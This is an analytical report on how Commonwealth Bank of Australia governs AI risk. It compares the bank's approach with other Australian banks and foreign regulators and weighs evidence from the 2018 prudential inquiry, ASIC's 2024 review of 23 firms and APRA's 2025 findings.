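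The bank's fraud models could also mistake a customer's AI agent for a criminal's software. Either might log in at 3 a.m., move through the screens faster than any person could and make six payments in a few seconds. Blocking this activity will frustrate customers who chose to use an agent, but if the bank trains its models to ignore it, fraud will become easier.

The bank's approval process for AI can't resolve this, because the bank neither builds nor buys the agents. The bank would have to rely on controls over its own systems. For example, it could give agents a separate login that lets them read balances but not make payments, or require customers to approve any payment to a new account. Either would be safer than having customers hand over their passwords.

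Restrictions would also benefit the bank commercially. An outside agent could compare savings rates every week and move a customer's money to whichever bank paid the most, and it would compete with the bank's Companion for the customer's attention. The bank may have good security reasons to limit such agents, but customers and regulators should ask it to explain which risk each limit addresses and why a narrower limit would not be enough.

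## Should AI be a risk category of its own?

A bank as large as Commonwealth Bank probably should have a separate category for AI risk. The category is most useful for seeing all the bank's AI in one place, and the people who already deal with each kind of harm should still handle AI failures. Commonwealth Bank's arrangement is close to this. Its main weakness is the definition of AI risk, which fits the loss of a competitive advantage better than harm to customers.

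### Two ways to classify the same risk

A bank can list AI as a material risk in its own right, with an owner, a policy and a risk appetite, or it can treat AI as a cause of risks it already lists. Under the second approach, a chatbot that leaks customer data is a privacy risk, a credit model that overestimates incomes is a model risk, and an outage at an AI company is a supplier risk. Nobody at the bank is responsible for AI risk as a whole, just as nobody is responsible for spreadsheet risk, even though spreadsheets have caused many losses.

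Commonwealth Bank lists AI as a sub-type of strategic risk but manages it through its existing risk framework, with some extra requirements for AI. The bank doesn't fully explain why AI has a separate entry, but it does describe what its sub-types of strategic risk have in common. They influence decisions that could change the bank's profits or business model, they affect other types of risk or are affected by them, and they have their own policies and teams. People who oppose a separate category usually argue that AI cuts across all the others, which the bank treats as a characteristic of the risks it lists separately.

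Environmental and social risk, another of these sub-types, shows how the combination can work. The bank has a policy and a committee for it, and specialists set the approach. Lenders apply that approach when they assess a borrower, and the bank lists this among its controls on credit risk. The bank's entries for credit and operational risk contain no similar line about AI, even though models assess loan applications. That may just reflect how the bank drafted the entries, since its AI Standard brings together requirements from other policies.

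### What a separate category adds

The clearest benefit of a separate category is that someone is responsible for AI risk as a whole. Commonwealth Bank lists seventeen policies and frameworks for operational risk alone. A customer chatbot could fall under at least six of them, including those on models, information security, data, suppliers, business continuity and product development. Each policy's owner could do a good job without anyone asking whether the bank should have the chatbot at all. A single AI standard would also spare developers from having to find the relevant rules in six places.

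A separate category also makes the board decide how much total AI risk to accept. Suppose six business units each launch two customer-facing AI systems built on the same supplier's model. Every unit is within its own limits, but the bank now has twelve systems that could all give bad answers in the same week if the supplier releases a faulty update. The board is unlikely to notice this from separate reports on cyber, model and supplier risk.

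The same applies to software that the bank builds once and uses many times. Commonwealth Bank calls the checks on Ceba's answers part of its "AI Guardrails-as-a-Service", a name that suggests several applications can share them. Sharing lets one improvement help every application, but it can also expose them all to the same fault. A team that looks after a single chatbot has little reason to think about the other applications.

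Another argument for treating AI as a separate risk is that rules for models don't cover some of what AI does. A bank mainly needs to check that a model predicting loan defaults is accurate and properly used. For an AI agent that can issue refunds, it matters at least as much which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can pay without approval and whether anyone can reverse a mistake. An agent could be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still be unsafe if the bank has set no maximum refund.

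Another gap is AI added to software that the bank already owns. A supplier might add an AI assistant to a program for managing customer records, and the staff who use the program may not realise that they have acquired a model. The bank's supplier and cyber security rules could cover the new feature, but only if somebody notices it. A team responsible for AI across the bank is more likely to look for such additions.

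### The objections

A bank can avoid double counting by recording each loss once and tagging its causes separately. Suppose a bank has five incidents that cost $10 million in total, $6 million from poor treatment of customers and $4 million from fraud. If AI played a part in incidents that cost $9 million, the bank can report that figure to its AI committee as a share of the $10 million, but it should not add the $9 million to the total. The tags are reliable only if staff apply them correctly, and a tag showing that AI was involved in a loss doesn't establish that AI caused it.

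Preventing specialists from becoming isolated is harder. An AI team may understand language models well but know little about the rules on financial hardship. The AI team and the hardship team may each assume that the other has checked what the chatbot tells people, so neither team checks it.

Commonwealth Bank has taken some sensible steps against this. By the end of 2025, more than 8,700 people had taken part in the AI risk course it created for risk professionals generally. That number doesn't show how much they learned, but the bank is at least not leaving the subject to a handful of experts. The non-financial risk committees in its business units also deal with operational, compliance and AI risk together, so the same people can see an AI failure and the complaints that follow. The bank did not include these committees' oversight of AI uses and incidents among its AI controls in August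 2025, but had added it a year later.

The strongest objection is that "AI" covers too much. The bank's category includes both the Customer Engagement Engine of 2015 and the fraud agent of 2026. A mistake by the engine might mean that a customer sees an irrelevant offer or misses a useful one, while a mistake by the agent could stop someone's rent payment. The two systems have so little in common that a single limit for both would be almost meaningless.

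A broad category can also produce misleadingly reassuring numbers. Suppose a bank wants to review its 1,000 older machine-learning models and 20 AI agents every year. It reviews 990 of the models on time but only 10 of the agents. The overall figure is 98 per cent, even though half the agents are overdue. The board would need separate indicators for systems that make predictions, systems that talk to customers and systems that act without waiting for approval, which would make the AI category mostly a heading for several different risks.

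A separate AI category may also stop being useful once almost every process involves AI, because a list of AI incidents will then be much the same as a list of all incidents. Commonwealth Bank reports that the share of its staff who say they use AI rose from 81 to 91 per cent in a year. Banks don't have a category for risks that involve computers, and a separate one for AI makes most sense while the technology is changing quickly and the owners of other risks are still learning how it fails. That could easily last for years, but the bank should expect to reconsider the category.

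### A test case: customers in financial hardship

To compare what each design would catch, suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers that only people in permanent jobs can ask to pause their loan repayments. Casual and self-employed workers can also apply, but the chatbot took its answer from an old web page about a relief scheme that has ended. A guardrail that compares the answer with the page would let it through, because the chatbot repeats the page accurately.

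Over six weeks, 900 customers receive the wrong answer. About 100 phone the bank anyway, and 20 complain. The other 800 give up. Some miss repayments, and some borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

If the bank treats AI only as a cause of other risks, the complaints team records 20 complaints about hardship. The web team finds the old page and deletes it. The model risk team tests the language model and correctly concludes that it summarised the page as it should have. Everyone has done their job, but the bank has three small records of one large failure. If its staff escalate only incidents that affect more than 50 customers, senior managers may never hear about it. Nobody has a particular reason to check whether the bank's other chatbots also search out-of-date pages.

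With a separate AI category, specialists would be more likely to open a single incident and find all 900 customers by searching the chatbot's records. They could stop the chatbot from answering questions about hardship and check other systems that use the same search software. But they might treat the incident as a search problem and close it once the chatbot answers correctly, without helping the 800 people who gave up. Someone who understands hardship has to contact those people, arrange relief and work out which fees to refund.

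The AI specialists could also underestimate the harm. Call centre staff may have read the same web page. If the staff gave another 300 customers the wrong answer, the chatbot's records would not include those customers, and the bank would compensate only 900 of the 1,200 people it had misled.

Under Australia's National Credit Code, a borrower can notify a lender of hardship orally or in writing, and the lender then has a limited time to respond. A customer who types "I can't make my repayments" to a chatbot may have given that notice. A chatbot specialist could easily miss this legal issue, which a hardship specialist should spot immediately.

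The failure would hardly show up in the bank's credit risk figures. If 40 of the customers eventually defaulted on loans of $500,000 each, the bank's loans in default would rise by $20 million. Commonwealth Bank had $10.9 billion of such loans in June 2026, so at a bank of its size the increase would be less than 0.2 per cent.

| | AI as a cause of other risks | AI as a separate category | Commonwealth Bank's combination |
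|---|---|---|---|
| How staff record it | Complaints, an outdated page and a model test, each in its own record | One AI incident | An operational or compliance incident that involves an AI System |
| Who acts first | Complaints and web teams | AI specialists | The person accountable for the incident |
| How many customers they find | 20, unless someone looks further | 900 from the chatbot's records | Depends on how far the investigation goes |
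| What they could miss | The common cause, and the same fault in other chatbots | Refunds, and customers misled by staff | A pattern across several business units |

Commonwealth Bank's combination would probably work better than either design alone. The bank lists hardship under compliance risk as an area where poor conduct can occur, so responsibility for the failure would naturally fall there. The usual incident process would apply, including the decision about compensation. The unit's non-financial risk committee could then consider the chatbot and the customers together.

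The arrangement is less convincing in how it handles incidents. The bank does not say whether the AI Risk Committee receives incident reports, so if three units had similar chatbot failures, it is unclear who would connect them. The board's Risk & Compliance Committee looks for common themes in serious cases, but each of these failures might seem too small to reach it.

The other problem is the definition. Taken literally, it covers irresponsible use of AI only if that use causes Commonwealth Bank to fail to carry out its strategy or lose competitive advantage. The 800 customers who quietly gave up might cause neither. The bank's staff would surely still treat the chatbot's answers as an AI problem, but an AI indicator based on this definition could stay green throughout the six weeks. The bank could fix this by expanding the definition to include harm to customers and others from an AI system's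 outputs or actions.

### What other Australian banks do

Unlike Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank (NAB) does not classify AI as a material risk of its own. NAB's *Annual Report 2025* lists eight material risks as of September 2025: strategic, credit, market, sustainability, balance sheet and liquidity, operational, compliance and conduct risk. NAB discusses AI under strategic risk, as one of several recent trends that could affect the bank. It warns that AI "may also amplify existing risks across other risk categories", especially if staff introduce new applications without adequate safeguards on privacy, consumer protection or discrimination.

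The two banks' views of AI are closer than their lists suggest. Like Commonwealth Bank, NAB worries about adopting AI too slowly as well as about using it carelessly, and both place the subject under strategic risk. They also disagree about which other subjects deserve a main category:

| Subject | Commonwealth Bank, August 2026 | NAB, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Sub-type of strategic risk | Trend discussed under strategic risk |
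| Environmental and social issues | Sub-type of strategic risk | Part of sustainability risk, a main category |
| Conduct towards customers | Part of compliance risk | Main category |

The lists are partly a matter of convention, so they don't show that Commonwealth Bank, which puts conduct a level lower, cares less about its customers, or that NAB cares less about AI. A bank can set strict limits on AI without giving it a category, and NAB's list doesn't show whether NAB has done so.

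In the hardship example, NAB's structure might even have an advantage. Conduct is a separate material risk at NAB, and the board's Customer Committee covers hardship, complaints and compensation for customers, so the harm would have a clear route to the directors. But NAB might find it harder to see that one AI system had caused several seemingly unrelated complaints. The full board oversees strategic risk directly and leaves the other seven categories to the risk committee, so the directors should at least discuss AI as a strategic question. From November 2025 NAB also had a group executive for digital, data and AI, Pete Steel, so a senior executive is responsible for AI, though his job is largely to get the bank to use it.

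According to Westpac's *Risk management*, the bank organises its framework by class of risk, supported by policies and risk appetite statements. In a job advertisement, *Senior Manager, DDAI Oversight* (2026), Westpac sought someone to provide independent oversight of "Data, Digital, and AI" projects, including product launches and other changes to the business. Grouping the three makes sense because they often fail together. In the hardship example, the chatbot had an out-of-date source and a search fault, but its language model behaved as intended. An AI specialist might look only at the language model. However, the advertisement describes one team's work and does not show whether Westpac treats AI as a separate material risk.

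### Was Commonwealth Bank first?

Commonwealth Bank claims a first for publishing its AI report, not for classifying AI as a material risk. The bank repeats the claim in *How CommBank uses AI to protect customers & power innovation*. MPA's *CommBank publishes industry-first report on artificial intelligence use* narrows it slightly, to the first *major* Australian lender to describe its AI practices across the whole organisation. iTnews didn't call the classification a first either.

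These two claims are easy to confuse because one report contained both the "first" and the classification. The evidence shows that Commonwealth Bank was ahead of NAB. It had AI on its list of material risks by August 2024, and NAB's list still did not include AI more than a year later. Showing that it was the first bank in Australia would also require comparing dated lists from Westpac, ANZ, Macquarie and the smaller banks. It would also require deciding whether a sub-type counts, because Commonwealth Bank might not be first if only main categories count and another bank had made AI one.

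### What supervisors abroad have asked for

Canada and the United Kingdom have approached AI largely through model risk. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so a Canadian bank can manage its AI under the same framework as its other models.

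The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. This expectation is set out in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. In a sense the statement calls for a separate risk category, but one that covers models in general and includes AI only as one kind of model.

Much of this thinking goes back to SR 11-7, guidance that the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits that definition, but a chatbot's answer about who qualifies for hardship relief does not, because it doesn't estimate a quantity. The guidance came more than a decade before banks had such chatbots, so it is more useful for understanding where the model-based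 approach came from than for deciding how to supervise AI now.

Singapore has moved closer to treating AI as a subject of its own. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents as well as older methods. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, assess how much each use matters and control it from development to retirement. A bank could do this whether it listed AI under operational risk, strategic risk or a separate heading, but it would struggle if nobody was responsible for AI across the whole bank.

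## Is there evidence that this kind of governance works?

There is good evidence that this kind of governance can fail, much of it from Commonwealth Bank's own past, and little direct evidence that it prevents AI failures. The main Australian reviews have checked whether firms have policies, committees and a risk appetite for AI, but none measured whether firms with them make fewer mistakes with AI.

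### The bank's record before 2018

In August 2017 APRA announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability after a run of scandals, including the mis-selling of credit card insurance and legal action by AUSTRAC over breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. A panel of three spent about six months interviewing directors and staff, surveying employees and reading the papers of the board and its committees. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), concluded that the bank's framework for operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice".

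The bank already managed operational and compliance risk with most of the measures it now applies to AI risk. It had written policies, indicators in its risk appetite statement, risk staff in the business units and a board committee for oversight. Its database held around 6,000 risks, 9,000 incidents and 3,000 issues, and the guide to its operational risk framework was 119 pages long. The panel found that staff concentrated on following the process, and that the bank struggled to form an overall picture of its risks from this information.

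The clearest example is the bank's handling of its controls against money laundering. Its internal auditors gave these controls a "red" report, their most serious kind, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the second report, they wrote that an issue from the first had not progressed because nobody owned the processes. The board's audit committee relied on summaries and didn't routinely receive these reports in full. It also didn't routinely question the managers responsible or insist on prompt follow-up. Some members of the board's risk committee could not remember receiving the reports.

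The auditors had therefore done their job three times, and the failure came afterwards. An independent reviewer who finds a fault in a chatbot will achieve just as little if nobody has to fix it by a set date.

The executives' own committee had a different weakness: it could only advise. The bank noticed problems with its credit card insurance in 2013, and its auditors identified mis-selling in 2015, but it did not announce the product's withdrawal until March 2018. Laker and colleagues blamed the delay on disagreement among executives, in a committee with no mandate to resolve it. The AI Risk Committee is also advisory, so it could run into the same problem.

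Setting up a committee also doesn't guarantee that it will stay active. The bank had an executive-level Data Governance Committee to keep standards consistent, but it had been inactive since late 2016. In August 2017 the board was still hearing that the bank's framework for managing data was incomplete.

### Indicators that measured the wrong thing

Until August 2017, the bank's risk appetite statement had five indicators for operational and compliance risk. Two of them measured how quickly staff recorded incidents and how quickly the bank told regulators about significant breaches. A business unit could have done well on both while its failures increased, as long as it reported them on time.

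The bank then introduced better indicators. By December 2017, they showed that almost 12 per cent of the key controls on its most serious risks were marginal or unsatisfactory, above the warning level of 10 per cent. In two areas, security and resilience, the share was above the limit of 20 per cent. But another indicator, the share of risks that remained high after the bank took its controls into account, was still within the board's risk appetite, so a director who looked only at that figure would not have seen the problem.

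One person told the panel that people at the bank assumed the controls were satisfactory because losses had been low. Low losses would not prove that AI controls work either, though it would be tempting to assume so. A chatbot may go for years without causing a large loss, either because its guardrails work or because nobody has yet asked a question they fail to handle.

### The penalty and the repair

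The bank had to hold the $1 billion that APRA added to its capital requirement in May 2018 as extra protection against losses, rather than hand it over as a fine. It could not pay this money to shareholders or use it to support more lending. The bank also gave APRA an enforceable undertaking (a formal promise to fix the problems) and appointed the consultancy Promontory to report on its progress every quarter.

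A little over three years later, Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had completed the repair plan. According to Kavanagh's *CBA completes remedial action plan*, Promontory agreed that the bank had addressed the weaknesses. It found that the board and executives had improved how they oversaw and challenged non-financial risks, and that it was clearer who owned each risk. APRA had already halved the extra requirement in November 2020. It did its own checks on whether the changes would last before removing the remaining $500 million (APRA, 2022).

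This is probably the strongest evidence in the bank's favour. People with access to its internal records examined the changes over several years, and the supervisor kept a costly penalty in place until it was satisfied. The panel had also asked for the executives' Non-Financial Risk Committee, which now sits above the business units' own committees.

This evidence is limited, though, because neither APRA nor Promontory was judging how the bank would handle generative AI. APRA lifted the last of the penalty on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also assessed whether the bank had changed its practices, which is easier to establish than how many failures the changes prevented. The changes did not stop the bank from misjudging its voice bot in 2025.

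### ASIC's review of 23 firms

ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) reports the first large Australian review of AI governance in finance. The review covered 624 uses of AI with some effect on consumers, all in place or in development in December 2023, at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. ASIC staff read the firms' policies and met 12 of the firms in June 2024.

About half of the firms had updated their risk policies or procedures for AI. Twelve had a policy or guidance that mentioned fairness or something similar, and ten had one on telling customers about AI. None seemed to have set up a specific way for customers to challenge a result that AI had influenced. ASIC then compared how much AI each firm used with how mature its governance was:

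| AI use | Governance | Firms | ASIC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Less mature | 2 | Governance lags behind AI use, the greatest risk |
| Significant | More mature | 8 | Broadly aligned, but could come under pressure |
| Limited | Less mature | 9 | Little risk at present |
| Limited | More mature | 4 | Governance is ahead of AI use |

ASIC's signs of maturity included an explicit mention of AI in the risk appetite statement, an AI committee, AI policies and reports to the board. Commonwealth Bank has at least the first three, so it would probably score well. But ASIC "did not test the outcomes from individual AI use cases". Its ratings reflect how well prepared a firm looked, so a highly rated firm could still give customers wrong answers.

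ASIC preferred executive-level committees with clear authority to make decisions, and criticised some that rarely met or had a vague mandate. Commonwealth Bank's AI Risk Committee seems to fall short of the kind ASIC preferred, and the bank hasn't published how often the committee meets.

ASIC's case studies are more informative than its ratings. Two firms used models to predict whether borrowers would default. At one, an outside supplier recalibrated the scores, and the firm admitted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". The other noticed unexpected scores during its weekly monitoring, traced the cause, checked for harm to customers and found none. Two cases prove very little, but in one of them a specific practice, weekly monitoring, led the firm to find a fault.

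A third firm required staff to enter every model in a central register. When ASIC asked for its list of AI uses, the firm discovered that some models were missing from the register, which its board could not have known from the policy.

The review is now dated. Only 5 per cent of the AI uses already in operation were generative, and most of the 624 uses reviewed did not involve dealing with customers directly. ASIC's concern about the future is less dated. Fourteen of the firms planned to use more AI, but only one of them seemed to have improved its governance first.

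### APRA's findings and the banks' reply

In late 2025 APRA examined AI at a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (retirement savings) trustees. Most firms accepted that APRA's existing standards applied to AI, but APRA wrote that "few have operationalised governance in practice". This gap closely resembles the one at Commonwealth Bank before 2018.

Many directors still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers about AI, and boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations. Few firms monitored their models continuously for problems such as bias or declining accuracy. Many internal audit teams lacked the skills or tools to assess AI, especially AI agents and AI-written code. Few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier. APRA also criticised a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which lends some support to Commonwealth Bank's decision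 to list AI as a separate material risk.

APRA did not name the firms. Commonwealth Bank is Australia's largest bank, so it is an obvious candidate for a sample of the largest banks, but the findings are about the group and may not apply to it. APRA also gave no numbers, so "few" could mean two firms or five.

The banks' lobby group rejected the criticism on the day APRA published it. Simon Birmingham, chief executive of the Australian Banking Association, said banks invest billions of dollars a year in cyber security and are "well positioned to respond to emerging AI technologies", according to The Nightly's *Banks warned by Australian Prudential Regulation Authority to lift their game* (2026). Banks do spend heavily on defence, but that doesn't answer APRA's other complaints, since a bank can have excellent cyber security and still fail to notice that a credit model has become less accurate.

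### Firms' confidence in themselves

A survey in the September 2026 guide by the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute suggests that firms are poor judges of their own AI governance. *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the 27 respondents said they already used AI and 74 per cent rated their management of AI risk as effective. Yet fewer than half had assessed the risks of their internal use of AI, and fewer than one in three had added AI-specific entries to their risk register.

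If all 27 respondents answered every question, 20 thought their risk management was effective and at most 13 had assessed the risks of their internal AI use, so at least seven were confident without having done that assessment. Some of them may have barely used AI internally, but the answers are still a good reason not to accept a bank's own rating, including Commonwealth Bank's, without knowing what the bank measured.

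### Why outcomes are hard to measure

Rankings of AI maturity don't show whether this kind of governance works. The best known for banks, the Evident AI Index, scores large banks on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency about responsible AI, largely from public information. A bank could improve its score by hiring more AI specialists and publishing more about its principles, even if its chatbot got worse. The index is a reasonable guide to which banks are investing in AI, but it doesn't measure harm to customers.

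Counting incidents is an unreliable alternative, because better governance can raise the count. Suppose two banks each have 50 AI failures a year. One monitors its systems closely and finds 40, and the other finds 10. The more careful bank would record four times as many incidents. A bank with better governance may also use more AI. In ASIC's review, the eight firms with significant AI use and more mature governance had 18 of the 22 generative AI systems in operation, so they would probably also have had most of the failures.

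Serious failures are also too rare for a simple comparison between banks. Suppose a large bank without an AI committee has a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year, and a committee halves this to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need a total of about 200 years of data from banks with a committee and 200 from banks without one. Australia has four major banks, so even if two of them went without a committee, collecting this data would take a century. Researchers could include banks from other countries, but they would then have to account for different laws and definitions of failure.

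Research on more familiar risks is mildly encouraging. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored US banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. The banks with higher scores before the global financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Banks with strong risk management may also be more cautious in other ways, which could explain some of the difference, and the study did not examine AI. But it makes it more plausible that it helps to give risk staff real power, which the 2018 panel thought Commonwealth Bank's risk staff lacked.

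A bank could produce better evidence about its own controls much faster. It could plant 50 known errors in a test version of a chatbot and count how many the reviewers and guardrails find. It could also introduce a new check in half of its business units first, then compare customer complaints about AI between the two halves. Both tests would show whether a control has any effect, but not whether the board had chosen the right risk appetite.

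### What outsiders cannot check

The strongest criticism of Commonwealth Bank's AI governance is that outsiders have to take most of it on trust. The bank does not appear to have published any of its AI limits, any breach of them or any decision of the AI Risk Committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever persuaded a business unit to drop a project. The Finance Sector Union could dispute the bank's claims about its voice bot because union members were answering the phones. Customers who get a wrong answer from a chatbot cannot see how often that happens.

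One reply is that APRA sees far more than the public does, including the risk appetite statement and notices of significant breaches. It can also threaten firms with more than bad publicity. In its April letter, APRA promised stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks.

The bank's history makes this reply only partly convincing. APRA reviewed the bank's operational risk framework in December 2015 and found gaps in its controls and little sign that risk staff were challenging the business. The review led the board to pay more attention to problems that had been open for years, but in 2018 the bank admitted that its business units did not fully own their risks. APRA had known about serious weaknesses for well over a year before AUSTRAC's court action made the bank's failings a public scandal, but it announced its inquiry only afterwards.

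The other reply, that details would help attackers, is a poor reason for keeping everything secret. Laker and colleagues published the share of the bank's key controls that were inadequate in each area within months of the bank measuring it. If they could reveal that more than a fifth of the key security controls were inadequate, it is hard to see why the bank couldn't publish how many AI limits it breached last year, or how many faults found by reviewers in its AI systems are overdue for repair. The second figure would be especially useful because overdue repairs were central to the money-laundering failure.

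### What regulators are doing next

In its August 2026 corporate plan, ASIC promised to pay more attention to AI, including how banks use it with customers. It followed in September with a review of the banking sector that focused particularly on emerging uses of AI (iTnews, *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*). In November it made consumer harm from AI one of its enforcement priorities for 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Regulator puts bank cost-of-living misconduct atop 2027 priorities*).

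As of early December 2026, ASIC does not appear to have published findings from the new review. Its earlier review was published about ten months after the date of the data, so the new results may not come out until the second half of 2027. They will be much more useful if ASIC this time tests what the banks' AI systems tell customers as well as reading the policies.

APRA will include disruption caused by AI in its 2027 stress test for the first time, according to *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026). The test could show whether banks can cope with a sudden shock, which matters because 80 of the 100 most important service providers APRA has identified are based overseas. It is unlikely to show whether a chatbot gives the right answer to someone who can't make their loan repayments.
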